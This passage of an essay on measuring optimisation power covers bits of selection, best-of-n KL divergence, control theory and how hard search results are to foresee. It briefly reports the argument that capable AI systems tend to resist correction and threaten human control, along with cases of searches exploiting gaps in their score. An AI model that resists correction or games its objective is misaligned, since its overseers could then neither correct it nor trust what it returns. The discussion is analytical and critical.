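Yudkowsky's measure varies from run to run because it depends on where the winner falls in the baseline, so we calculate its average. Let u be the share of the baseline at least as good as a given draw. For a random draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln u follows the exponential distribution with mean 1. The lifetime of a light bulb that fails at random without ageing follows the same distribution. The best of n draws has the largest −ln u, so it corresponds to the last of n bulbs to fail. On average, the first bulb fails after 1/n of the mean lifetime, the second fails 1/(n−1) later, and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for one full mean lifetime. The total is the harmonic number H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 1,000 draws, this is about 7.49, or 10.8 bits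 after dividing by ln 2.

The third figure is the *KL divergence* of the search's results from the baseline. For each outcome, we divide the probability that the search returns it by its baseline probability and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the search returns each outcome. It is zero only if the search returns every outcome as often as the baseline does. Some methods for limiting a search cap this number.

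With best-of-n, a candidate that beats a share v of the baseline is n × vⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be the winner as to be a single random draw, because it can be any of the n draws and all the others must be worse. The average of ln v for the winner is −1/n, so the KL divergence is

ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For 1,000 draws this is about 5.9 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, or 8.5 bits.

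| Draws | Simple count | Average of Yudkowsky's measure | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1.4 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 18.5 |

Yudkowsky's measure comes out above the simple count because, on a logarithmic scale, a search is much more likely to get lucky than to get equally unlucky. The best of 1,000 draws lands in the top 1/10,000 of the baseline in about one run in ten, but misses the top 1/100 in only about one run in 23,000. The KL divergence comes out below the count because only the best possible candidate is 1,000 times as likely to come from the search as from a single baseline draw. A candidate that beats 99.9% of the baseline is about 368 times as likely, and log₂(368) is 8.5.

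The gaps settle at about 0.8 and 1.4 bits as the number of draws grows, so they matter mainly when selection is weak. A single random draw averages 1.4 bits on Yudkowsky's measure even though nothing has been selected, so a result of one or two bits is not evidence of a search.

The direction of the KL divergence matters much more. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives n − 1 − ln n for the reverse direction, which averages over the baseline distribution instead of the search's results. For 1,000 draws that is about 992 nats instead of 5.9, because most of the baseline consists of ordinary candidates that the search almost never returns.

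These figures all assume that there are no ties. If the candidates are the two sides of a fair coin, with heads scoring higher, the best of 1,000 tosses is almost certain to be heads, and the KL divergence cannot exceed one bit, but the formula gives 8.5 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses a case with the same arithmetic to show that the gap between the formula and the actual divergence can grow without limit. It is therefore safer to treat the formula as an upper bound, particularly for a language model that gives a few answers most of the time.

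### The choice of baseline

If the baker's recipe also allowed a choice between a pinch of salt and a cupful, and every loaf with a cupful scored zero, F would be the best of 16 loaves. The selection strength would be 4 bits instead of 3, although any baker would rule out the cupful without a test. A baseline taken from habit can lower the figure. If the baker already makes F nine days out of ten, returning F has a selection strength of only 0.15 bits.

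Yudkowsky accepted this dependence and used it to explain why people are often unimpressed by machines. A solution that seems obvious to a person has a high probability in that person's baseline, so it scores few bits, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. The measure also depends on how the work is divided. The chess computer Deep Blue was a single piece of work for its programmers, but its bits keep adding up if each game is counted separately.

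Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews several such measures, thought the problem was more serious. One pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A baseline that reflects this must already include a judgement about how hard each task is, which is what the measure was supposed to provide. Another objected that someone who fully understood a system would never be surprised by its results, so nothing would count as an optimiser. The reply was that the measure uses how surprised an observer would be if they assumed no optimiser was present, whatever they actually believe.

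That reply works for a search over a list, because removing the selection leaves random draws. It helps less with a person or a company, because someone has to decide what the world would be like without them. Filan's bottle cap and Go player are problem cases for this comparison.

Yudkowsky's use of a high figure as evidence that something was optimising also faces a statistical objection. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined knowing that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The measure gives the probability of a result at least this good without an optimiser, but an observer also needs to know how probable the actual result would be with one.

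### Effort and difficulty

The formula doesn't account for the time or computing power a search uses, so exhaustive search always gets the highest possible score, however long it takes. Commenters argued about this under Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), where one complained that the measure gives full marks to a "brain-dead algorithm". Another replied that the measure applies to a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline. If a machine has a year to produce something and its exhaustive search is still unfinished when the year ends, it scores zero.

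The reply is right about finished results, but it means that the figure describes one run on one machine and can't be used to compare algorithms in general. Even with identical deadlines, it is a poor guide to how hard a problem was. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true. Suppose a program must find the one 200-bit number that gives a required total when added to a given number. A random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the answer scores 200 bits, yet subtraction finds it at once. If a formula has 200 true-or-false variables and only one assignment satisfies it, that assignment also scores 200 bits, but no known method finds such assignments quickly in every case.

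The best-of-n calculation suggests a partial remedy, which is to compare the bits with the number of tests. Random drawing gets about log₂ n bits from n tests. A search that reaches 20 bits with 1,000 tests gets about 10 bits more than random drawing would, so it must have used some structure in the space or some earlier knowledge. Exhaustive search gains nothing over random drawing by this measure, because finding the best of a million candidates is worth 19.9 bits and takes a million tests, whose logarithm is also 19.9. The comparison still leaves out how long each test takes and how much work went into designing the procedure.

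### How much better the outcome is

The measure uses the order of the scores and ignores their sizes. Loaf F scores one point more than C and gets one bit more, while C scores four points more than H, the third best, and gets only 0.6 bits more. Armstrong objected that the measure therefore reflects how hard a solution would be to find, not how good it is. In his view, an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear.

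A commenter answered that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. I find nothing wrong with that answer, but it does

 mean that anyone who cares about quality has to read the score alongside the bits.

Several people have tried to make the measure reflect how much better one outcome is than another. This requires a *utility function*, a score whose differences matter as well as its order. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change which gambles a person should prefer, so it should not change the measure. In John Wentworth's approach, each outcome gets a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that bits then become another name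 for units of utility. The measure therefore depends on the scale, and F would beat C by one bit, or by two bits if the tasters marked out of 200.

The post's own measure counts utility upwards from the worst outcome. It uses the share of the baseline's expected total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Counted from the worst loaf, the eight loaves have 173 points in total, and F has 41 of them, which gives it 2.1 bits. Adding an imaginary loaf that scores minus a million and has no chance of being baked moves the measure towards Yudkowsky's figure and raises F to 3 bits, although the post says that such an addition can make the measure arbitrarily low. The post's objection still holds, because a loaf that nobody can bake should not affect the result.

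A follow-up to the post shows why a better formula is hard to find. It sets six requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should make only small changes in the measure.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number should make no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities should make no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level should get zero.
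- An action with higher expected utility should get a higher figure.
- A random mixture of two actions should get the matching average of their figures.

Any measure that meets all six is just expected utility, shifted so that the baseline gets zero and divided by some unit. The loaves average 59.6 points. With that average as the baseline and the gap between best and worst as the unit, F gets 0.47 and C gets 0.45. These numbers are sensible, but they add no information to the tasters' marks. The result is an impossibility only if the measure must also provide new information, which is an informal requirement.

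Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six requirements. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain scores 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between the best and the worst averages 0.79 bits, even though the gamble's expected utility is 2 rather than 3. Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging requirement instead, and measuring an action by the smallest KL divergence from the baseline needed to achieve at least the same expected utility.

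People disagree about whether any of this is needed. One commenter on the 2023 post argued that optimisation requires only an ordering, and that sizes matter only to an agent that must choose between gambles. By contrast, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes the purely ordinal definition as "quite limiting".

### Knowing what the search was selecting for

Yudkowsky argues that a supposed goal must shorten the description of what happens by more information than it takes to describe the goal. Without this requirement, an observer could take any irregular pattern of 30 coin tosses, claim that a mind wanted exactly that pattern, and count the result as 30 bits of selection. Describing that goal takes 30 bits and saves only 30, so it fails the requirement. A supposed wish to win at chess can meet it, because the wish takes few words to describe and helps to predict the results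 of many games.

An automated search has an ordering because somebody wrote the score. But the figure measures selection for that score, not for the intended aim. Suppose the baker really wants bread that keeps for two days. If F ranks first of the eight for taste but fifth for keeping, it has 3 bits of selection for taste and only 0.7 for keeping.

### When selection requires information

The measures so far describe a result but not the information needed to achieve it. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a theorem that connects the two for controllers, which steer a system instead of picking from a list. They first stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* and gave a new proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

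The theorem measures success by the fall in *entropy*, which is the uncertainty about a system's state in bits. Eight equally likely states have 3 bits of entropy, and a known state has none. The system starts in a random state X, the controller takes an action C, and the system moves to a new state X′ with probabilities that depend on X and C. In its basic form the theorem assumes a finite number of states, a fixed set of actions and a single step. A blind controller chooses its action without regard to X. A sighted controller's action depends on X, and the *mutual information* I(X; C) is the number of bits that the action reveals about the starting state. The theorem is

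fall in entropy ≤ largest fall that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution + I(X; C).

Suppose an oven is equally likely to be at any of 64 whole-degree temperatures, which is 6 bits of entropy. The controller can only shift the temperature up or down by a chosen amount. If it has no information about the temperature, its shift moves all 64 possibilities together and removes no uncertainty. If a thermometer shows which of eight 8-degree bands the oven is in, the controller can choose the shift that moves that band onto a fixed target band. Eight possible temperatures then remain, so entropy falls by 3 bits, exactly the amount of information the thermometer supplied.

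The proof takes three steps. First, on the occasions when the controller takes one particular action, it behaves just like a blind controller facing a narrower range of starting states, so it cannot reduce their entropy by more than the blind maximum. Second, averaging over all the actions shows that someone who knows the action has an uncertainty about the final state of at least H(X|C) minus the blind maximum, where H(X|C) is the uncertainty about the starting state given the action. Third, someone who does not know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state. Subtracting the final entropy from the starting entropy H(X) therefore gives at most the blind maximum plus H(X) − H(X|C), which is the mutual information, and this is the theorem.

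The theorem implies that a controller which beats the blind maximum by 3 bits must have had at least 3 bits of information about the starting state, but having that information does not guarantee a good result. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution through a noisy sensor and subtracts the whole reading. If the noise varies as much as the quantity, this leaves the quantity as uncertain as before, although the reading carries half a bit of information about it. Subtracting half the reading instead removes the full half bit of uncertainty.

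Touchette and Lloyd summarise the theorem by saying that a bit of information gives at most one bit of improvement over blind control. This is easy to misread, because the blind controller in the theorem may start from a different and more convenient distribution. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) showed that one bit can give far more improvement when both controllers start from the same distribution. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a machine holds 100 random bits. If the controller names the switch's position correctly, the machine sets all 100 bits to zero, and otherwise it leaves them alone. A blind guess removes 50 bits of entropy on average, while a controller that sees the switch removes 100, so one observed bit gives an improvement of 50 bits. The theorem still holds, because a blind controller that always faced an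 "up" switch could also remove 100 bits.

In some cases, the theorem also doesn't require a controller to observe anything. If the oven has an off switch that always brings it to room temperature, a blind controller can remove all 6 bits, so no reduction in entropy could prove that a controller had read the thermometer. The off switch is useless to a baker who needs 220 degrees, but the theorem doesn't account for this because entropy measures only how narrow the final temperature range is, not whether anyone wants the oven in that range.

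### Comparing searches

Selection strength is most useful for comparing searches that share the same space, baseline and score. If one search returns a candidate in the top thousandth and another returns one in the top millionth, the second search's selection strength is about 10 bits higher, and matching its result by random drawing would take about a thousand times as many draws. The difference is also more robust than the two figures. F's selection strength is one bit higher than C's whether or not the list includes the eight oversalted loaves, because adding bad candidates shrinks both shares by the same factor.

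Exact figures are rarely available, as Yudkowsky conceded, but sampling can give a lower bound. If 1,000 random candidates all score below the winner, the share of candidates that match or beat it is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the selection strength is at least 8.4 bits. Establishing a lower bound of 20 bits this way takes about three million samples.

Figures from different spaces are not comparable in this way. A setting that has no effect on the score adds nothing to the figure, but a setting with one disastrous option, such as the cupful of salt, adds a bit. Anyone who avoids the obvious mistakes in a space with a hundred such settings gets a hundred bits. For the same reason, the number is not a way to rank systems by danger. The 200-bit subtraction is harmless, whereas in one of Yudkowsky's examples the world is saved or destroyed depending on the position of a single switch,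 and setting it takes one bit.

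## Foreseeing what a search will return

Selection strength describes a finished search. Before a search starts, someone who knows the search space and the score can sometimes predict the winner, but sometimes knows only that it will come from that space. How much they can predict depends mainly on how much structure the score has.

Fitting a line by least squares is an easy case. Suppose the points are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6), so the average x is 1 and the average y is 3. The best slope is

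Σ(xᵢ − 1)(yᵢ − 3) / Σ(xᵢ − 1)² = 5/2.

The best line passes through the point of averages, so its intercept is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The best of the infinitely many possible lines is therefore y = 2.5x + 0.5. We can use the same algebra to predict how the best line will change if the data change. For example, raising the last point from 6 to 7 makes the slope 3 and the intercept 1/3.

At the other extreme, the score has no structure. Suppose N candidates have N different scores, and every way of assigning the scores to the candidates is equally likely. A search tests candidates one at a time, never repeats one, and may use the scores so far to choose the next. Those scores give no reason to favour one untested candidate over another, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, because swapping the scores of any two untested candidates gives an equally likely assignment that also matches the scores seen so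 far.

The first test therefore finds the best candidate with probability 1/N. It misses with probability (N − 1)/N, and the best candidate is then equally likely to be any of the N − 1 left, so the second test finds it with probability (N − 1)/N × 1/(N − 1) = 1/N. The same cancellation gives 1/N for every later test, so after k tests the search has found the best candidate with probability k/N, whatever order it used.

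If a forecaster sees only how the tested candidates rank, the leader after k of N tests has a k/N probability of winning. Each untested candidate still has a probability of 1/N, as it had at the start. After 900 of 1,000 tests, the leader has a 90% chance of winning, and the other 10% is spread evenly over the last 100 candidates. If the baker's scores had no structure, loaf C would have had an even chance of winning when it led after four of the eight tests, and E, F, G and H would have had 12.5% each.

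Most real problems fall between these extremes. W. Ross Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) gives an example with 144 squares, of which 40 are black and count as solutions. If the black squares are scattered at random, finding one takes about 3.6 trials. In his second arrangement, some regions of the grid are chequered and the others are all white. A searcher who hits two white squares in a row can tell that they are in a white region and jump four squares to a chequered one, where the first or second trial succeeds. This brings the average down to about 2.4 trials. A forecaster who knows this pattern can also rule out every square in the white regions before the search begins.

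### Predicting a stronger player

Chess has plenty of structure, yet a weak player cannot foresee every move a strong one will make. Yudkowsky explains why in his 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises*. If he could predict exactly where a stronger opponent would move in any position, he could make the same moves himself, and the opponent would not be stronger.

The argument rules out only perfect prediction. Yudkowsky, who describes himself as a very weak player, can guess that the former world champion Garry Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing his king's pawn than his king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov will not allow checkmate on the next move if he can avoid it. Yudkowsky is less sure that Kasparov won't expose his queen, because he might have missed a reason for the sacrifice. But he can predict with great confidence that Kasparov will win.

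A thought experiment in the same post shows that being unable to predict Kasparov's moves is different from thinking they are close to random. Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for every position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each possible move. A computer then plays by drawing moves at random with those probabilities. He assigns the same probabilities to the computer's moves as to Kasparov's, but he expects to beat the computer easily and to lose to Kasparov.

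Suppose Yudkowsky always assigns a total probability of 2% to moves that look like blunders to him. Over 40 moves, the computer has a 55% chance of making at least one such move, and it will usually be a real blunder. Kasparov may play such moves just as often, but only when he has seen something that Yudkowsky has not. Each forecast covers only one move, so none reflects the fact that Kasparov's moves work together.

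Surprise alone is therefore no evidence of ability. A commenter on the post pointed out that an opponent who moves completely at random is also surprising, but each surprise makes that opponent more likely to lose. Stronger players can't foresee everything weaker ones do, either. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target*, another post in the series, remarked that Kasparov would know a weak opponent was going to lose a piece eventually, but not when.

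In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than another grandmaster, "Mr. G", when he would make identical guesses about both players' moves. He answers that the belief is a prediction about who will win when they play each other. He compares it to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict the destination without being able to predict any of the turns, or even knowing where the drive starts, but he must believe that the driver wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city.

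Commenters objected that many things are predictable in this way without any intelligence. A pinball bounces unpredictably but still ends up in the hole at the bottom. A commenter on the 2012 rerun of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of coin tosses. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will almost certainly be within 1.5 percentage points of 50%.

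One reply under the original post seems right to me, and it uses the same idea as the randomised chess player. The probabilities for each bounce or toss are enough to work out the final result. The probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out the result of his game, because the computer has the same probabilities and loses. A forecaster also has to know that his moves are aimed at winning. This isn't mysterious, since a thermostat works the same way, as another commenter pointed out. Its owner can predict next week's room temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

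A forecaster needs to know both what the player is aiming for and how able the player is. According to *Aiming at the Target*, someone who doesn't know which colour Kasparov is playing can't predict whether White or Black will win, which is not the same as predicting a draw. Yudkowsky ranks possible outcomes by how much a person prefers them, and the more able he thinks the person is, the more probability he puts on the high-ranking outcomes. If a powerful enemy makes a good outcome unlikely, he still expects an able person to lose less badly than a less able one would.

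An automated search ranks candidates by score, so a forecaster can predict that the winner will score well. This is less informative than predicting a win in chess, because anyone who knows the rules can recognise a checkmate, while the high-scoring candidates may have no description other than their high scores. If a search usually achieves about 10 bits of selection, its winner will probably be in the top thousandth of the baseline. With a million equally likely candidates, that is about a thousand, and the forecaster may have to test the whole million to identify them.

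A simpler form of the argument from ability also applies here. Anyone who could name the winner for every problem of some type without searching would not need the search. People often run a search because nobody knows the answer, so in those cases it is unsurprising that nobody foresees the winner.

### Running a copy of the program

Chess programs seem to be a counterexample to the claim that a search's results are hard to foresee, because anyone can run a second copy. Two copies of Stockfish will make the same moves if they have the same settings, use one processor thread each and examine a fixed number of positions before each move, so a beginner with a laptop can predict them all.

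The argument survives, because the beginner and the laptop together also play as well as Stockfish. But the example shows that a program's unpredictability depends partly on what the predictor has to work with. The LessWrong entry *Optimization*, as Yudkowsky revised it in May 2026, accepts this. It describes optimisation as a viewpoint that helps people predict Stockfish in their heads, but doesn't help them predict a rolling ball. It also says that Stockfish is in principle knowable in more detail than the ball, whose path is subject to physical noise. In his 2008 post *Optimization*, Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison with billiards, where the only way to predict the final position of the balls is normally to follow every collision. A predictor with enough computing power could follow every step in Stockfish too, and wouldn't need the idea that it is trying to win.

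Running a copy can reveal a search's result early, but the copy still has to carry out the search. If a search takes ten days, someone with a computer ten times as fast can start it at the same moment and learn the winner nine days early. The copy must also match the original in every relevant detail. A different random seed can lead an evolutionary search to a different winner, and a program that splits its work between processors can give different results on two runs because of small differences in timing.

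A beginner could beat a program that always repeats its moves by memorising a winning line that a stronger program had found in advance. This would not make the beginner a good player. It is consistent with the argument, which concerns someone who can predict the program's move in every position, not just in one rehearsed game.

### Whether a machine can outplay its designer

People had debated a version of this question long before Stockfish. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) accepted that a chess machine might defeat the designer of its program, though the designer could easily weaken it. Ashby took up the question in a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* According to an editor's introduction to his papers, he argued that a machine that can learn from its own experience can come to show more design than its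 designer put into it, contrary to the common view. The extra design comes from the environment, which supplies information that the designer never had.

In his 1956 paper, Ashby answers the critic who says that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He argues that producing ideas is easy. With a suitable code, the random collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out any given 13-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The hard part is selecting the right idea, and a person can hand over most of that selection. Suppose a man knows only two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit choice, so the man has determined the result without making most of the selection himself.

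Ashby had also built a machine that worked this way, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes and four needles, and it changed the settings in the boxes whenever the needles were not stable at their central positions. He supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers but did not foresee in detail which would bring the needles back.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that, contrary to popular belief, a machine can produce things that people have not put into it. His main example was a program that improved at checkers (draughts) by adjusting the weights it gave to various features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, with tactics that might be "quite unforeseen". It was still clumsy in the endgame, because it used the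 same strategy at every stage.

Wiener thought people might well be able to understand any machine they make "sooner or later", but he worried that the understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task, too late to prevent a disaster. As with the second copy of Stockfish, foreseeing the result depends on whether the predictor is fast enough.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* a few months later with an article subtitled "A Refutation". He insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Even a machine that rewrote its own rules or designed a better machine, he argued, would do so only because someone had told it how to proceed.

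I think Samuel was right about where the program's behaviour came from, but this does not refute what Wiener said about foresight. The factors of 8,051 follow from the number itself, yet a person can write down 8,051 without knowing them. Samuel could hardly have foreseen every move of his program, since he had reported in 1959 that it learned to play better than he did. He also allowed that a trained "neural net" might be an exception, because its connections would be unknown and its precise behaviour therefore unpredictable and potentially dangerous. In 1960 the largest such nets were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and Samuel wrote that if practical ones appeared, people would have to look at the matter much more closely than he or Wiener had.

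### Near-ties

Predicting which candidate a search will return can be hard even when the search isn't outplaying an opponent. One reason is that the best candidates may have nearly equal scores. If N candidates have random scores between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, the average gap between the best and the second best is 100/(N + 1). That is about 11 marks for eight candidates, 0.1 for 1,000, and 0.0001 for a million.

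Suppose a forecaster can estimate every score to within half a mark. With eight candidates, the best is more than a mark ahead 92% of the time, and the forecaster can then name it with certainty. With a million candidates, about 10,000 are within a mark of the top and any of them could win, so the forecaster knows the winning score almost exactly but not which candidate has it. Similarly, a delivery firm that knows its distances only to the nearest 100 metres can't tell which of two routes is shorter if they differ by 20 metres.

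Adding candidates does not always have this effect. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, like the light-bulb lifetimes in the best-of-n calculation, the winner's average lead equals the mean score, however many candidates there are. Near-ties are therefore a bigger problem where scores have a ceiling, as in an exam marked out of 100.

### What the score leaves free

A search may also return features that the score does not determine. If the baker adds a choice of six colours for the tin, there are 48 loaves instead of eight, and six of them tie at 79. The colour of the winning tin then depends only on the order in which someone typed the options. With 20 irrelevant yes-or-no settings, more than a million candidates tie for first place.

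*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who use evolutionary search, includes another example. A program for designing optical systems produced a design with excellent optical properties and a lens 20 metres thick, because nobody had made thickness part of the score. Whether such a design is useful depends on whether the score measures the right things, but a forecaster who assumed a sensible thickness would have been wrong either way.

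Trained models have many features of this kind, because their score depends only on the training examples. Suppose a model has to answer yes or no for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts. If the training examples cover 1,000 of them, a model can get all the examples right and answer the remaining 24 in any of 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways. The procedure will return a model that answers in one of these ways, and the score has no influence on which.

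*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained to recognise insects from ordinary photographs. Most of the insects are on leaves, so the model can get a good score by treating foliage as a sign of an insect, and it may fail when an insect appears on an unusual background. The training photographs alone don't determine whether the model learns to recognise insects or leaves.

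### Searches that stop short

Even a forecaster who could work out the best candidate in the whole space might be wrong about the winner, because the search may never reach that candidate, just as the hill climber that started from loaf A never reached F. Maier and colleagues argue that this sort of gap is close to universal in machine learning. They use the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training produces a model that really does optimise its objective, and they divide the shortfall into three parts. These invented error rates for a photograph-labeller show how the division works:

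| Rule for labelling photographs | Errors on new photographs | Name of the added error |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule possible | 2% | |
| Best rule that the network can represent | 3% | Approximation error: 1 point |
| Rule that fits the training photographs best | 5% | Estimation error: 2 points |
| Rule that training returns | 6% | Optimisation error: 1 point |

The network is too small to represent the best rule. The training photographs are only a sample, so the rule that fits them best is not the one that works best on new photographs. Training also stops before it finds even the rule that best fits the sample. Maier and colleagues conclude that a trained model almost surely misses the optimum, however well someone specifies the objective.

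They state in their derivation that none of the three errors can be negative, but the optimisation error can be. The rule that best fits the training photographs may have fitted chance features of the sample, and a run that stops earlier may return a rule that makes 4.5% errors on new photographs instead of 5%, so that the optimisation error is minus half a point. Engineers often stop training early for this reason. The conclusion still stands, because the model would reach the optimum only if the errors cancelled exactly.

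The result of a search is also harder to foresee when a system can change what it is scored on. If a recommendation system alters what people like to watch, the scores of all the possible systems change during the search, and a forecast based on the original scores goes out of date.

The rest of their paper makes a stronger claim about foresight. The score can differ from the developer's aim, and beyond some point a higher score may mean a worse result. They argue that nobody can locate that point in advance, because it depends on how often the score and the aim differ by extreme amounts, and nobody can write the aim as a formula. They add the premise that capable systems tend to resist correction, and conclude that the most general AI systems need a limit on optimisation to prevent a loss of human control. This argument is much less secure than their point about training. They acknowledge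 that the mathematical results they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. A developer can also measure how well a system meets an aim without a formula for it, by asking people to judge samples of its output. But samples rarely include extreme cases, so this would not always give enough warning.

### Recorded surprises

Most of the stories in the collection by Lehman and colleagues come from the researchers who ran the searches. In one, Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits, so that it could find one that still worked if a leg was damaged. They divided gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, with five levels from never to always. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types, and the search looked for the fastest gait of each type. In one type, no foot ever touched the ground. The team thought this was impossible, but the search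 found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

In another case, Babak Hodjat was testing an evolutionary system on a standard problem in which a set of rules must pick out one of several input signals and pass it on. The system produced a solution with fewer rules than the task seemed to need. The researchers suspected a scoring error, so they tried the solution on every possible input, and it was correct every time. The solution relied on the order in which the software applied the rules, which the researchers had not considered when they judged how many were necessary.

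Both forecasts failed because of an assumption the forecaster had not noticed, in one case about which way up a robot walks and in the other about whether the order of the rules matters. These cases show how foresight can go wrong, but not how often it does, because the collection contains the stories its contributors found worth telling. If one run in a thousand surprised anybody, a million runs would produce a thousand stories to choose from. Someone with different experience might also have easily foreseen some of the surprises.

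The best-known surprise of this kind came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was one that professionals would hardly ever play at that stage, and some commentators thought at first that it was a mistake. A neural network in AlphaGo, trained to predict human moves, estimated the chance that a human would choose it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo's search still rated the move highly, and the program won the game.

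People had foreseen neither AlphaGo's move nor its win, although the usual moral is that anyone could have foreseen the win. Lee had said before the match that he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, and many other professionals also expected him to win. AlphaGo won 4–1. A forecaster can use the argument from ability to predict the result only once it is clear which player is stronger, and this usually takes a record of earlier games. Lee's single victory, in the fourth game, depended on a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about one in 10,000.

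### What can be known beforehand

If every candidate in the search space has some property, the winner will have it too. The hard constraints at the University of British Columbia, for example, guaranteed before the search ran that no exam room would be overfull, even though nobody could say which room a particular section would get. This holds however strong or strange the search is. The same reasoning can make a search safer, if someone can prove that every candidate has the property that matters.

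*Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, makes a similar point about chess. A novice can't imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice can rule this out because the program can only output legal moves, whereas a robot with an arm might do it.

The property has to hold for every candidate the search can return, including those nobody has pictured. The claim that a robot needs its feet to walk only described the gaits people had in mind. It was false for the search space as a whole, and a proof would have had to cover robots lying on their backs.

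We can often put limits on the winning score as well, even without knowing which candidate will win. If a delivery firm already has a 100 km route for its 20 stops, and the shortest road into each stop is at least 2.5 km long, the best route must be between 50 and 100 km. A search that starts with the 100 km route and keeps the best route it finds can't return a longer one.

Averages can give more precise predictions than limits. If scores are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best of n random draws averages 100 × n/(n + 1), which is 90.9 for ten draws, 99.0 for 100 and 99.9 for 1,000. The jth draw is the best so far with probability 1/j, so 1,000 draws produce an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5 leaders, counting the first. But each draw has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best overall.

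Similarly, when developers train large language models with more computing power, the average error usually falls along a smooth curve. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes fitting such a curve to smaller models, which used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and using it to predict GPT-4's final error accurately. The curve could not be used to predict GPT-4's weights, and a model's average error does not determine how well it will do at a particular task. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but found other abilities harder to forecast. On one test of whether a model judges a decision by its expected value instead of by how it happened to turn out, larger models had been doing steadily worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

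## Judging whether the winner is as good as its score

A search returns the candidate with the highest score, and that score may overstate how good the candidate is. The baker's tasters gave loaf F 79 points and loaf C 78. If their marks for the same loaf vary by a few points from day to day, F may have won because it was tasted on a lucky day. Its 79 is then more likely to be too high than too low, because a loaf is more likely to win when its mark errs upwards.

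### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that choosing the highest estimate produces it even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

Suppose each candidate's score is its true worth plus an error, and both are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of ten draws from the original distribution averages 1.54, so the best of ten scores averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2. Because worth and error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of a score, so the winner's expected worth is 1.1.

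| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Expected worth of the winner | Expected worth of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The winning score overstates the winner's worth by 1.1 after ten candidates and by 2.3 after 1,000. But the winner's worth also grows with the number of candidates, and the highest scorer still has the highest expected worth, so this overestimate is not a reason to search less or to pick a different candidate.

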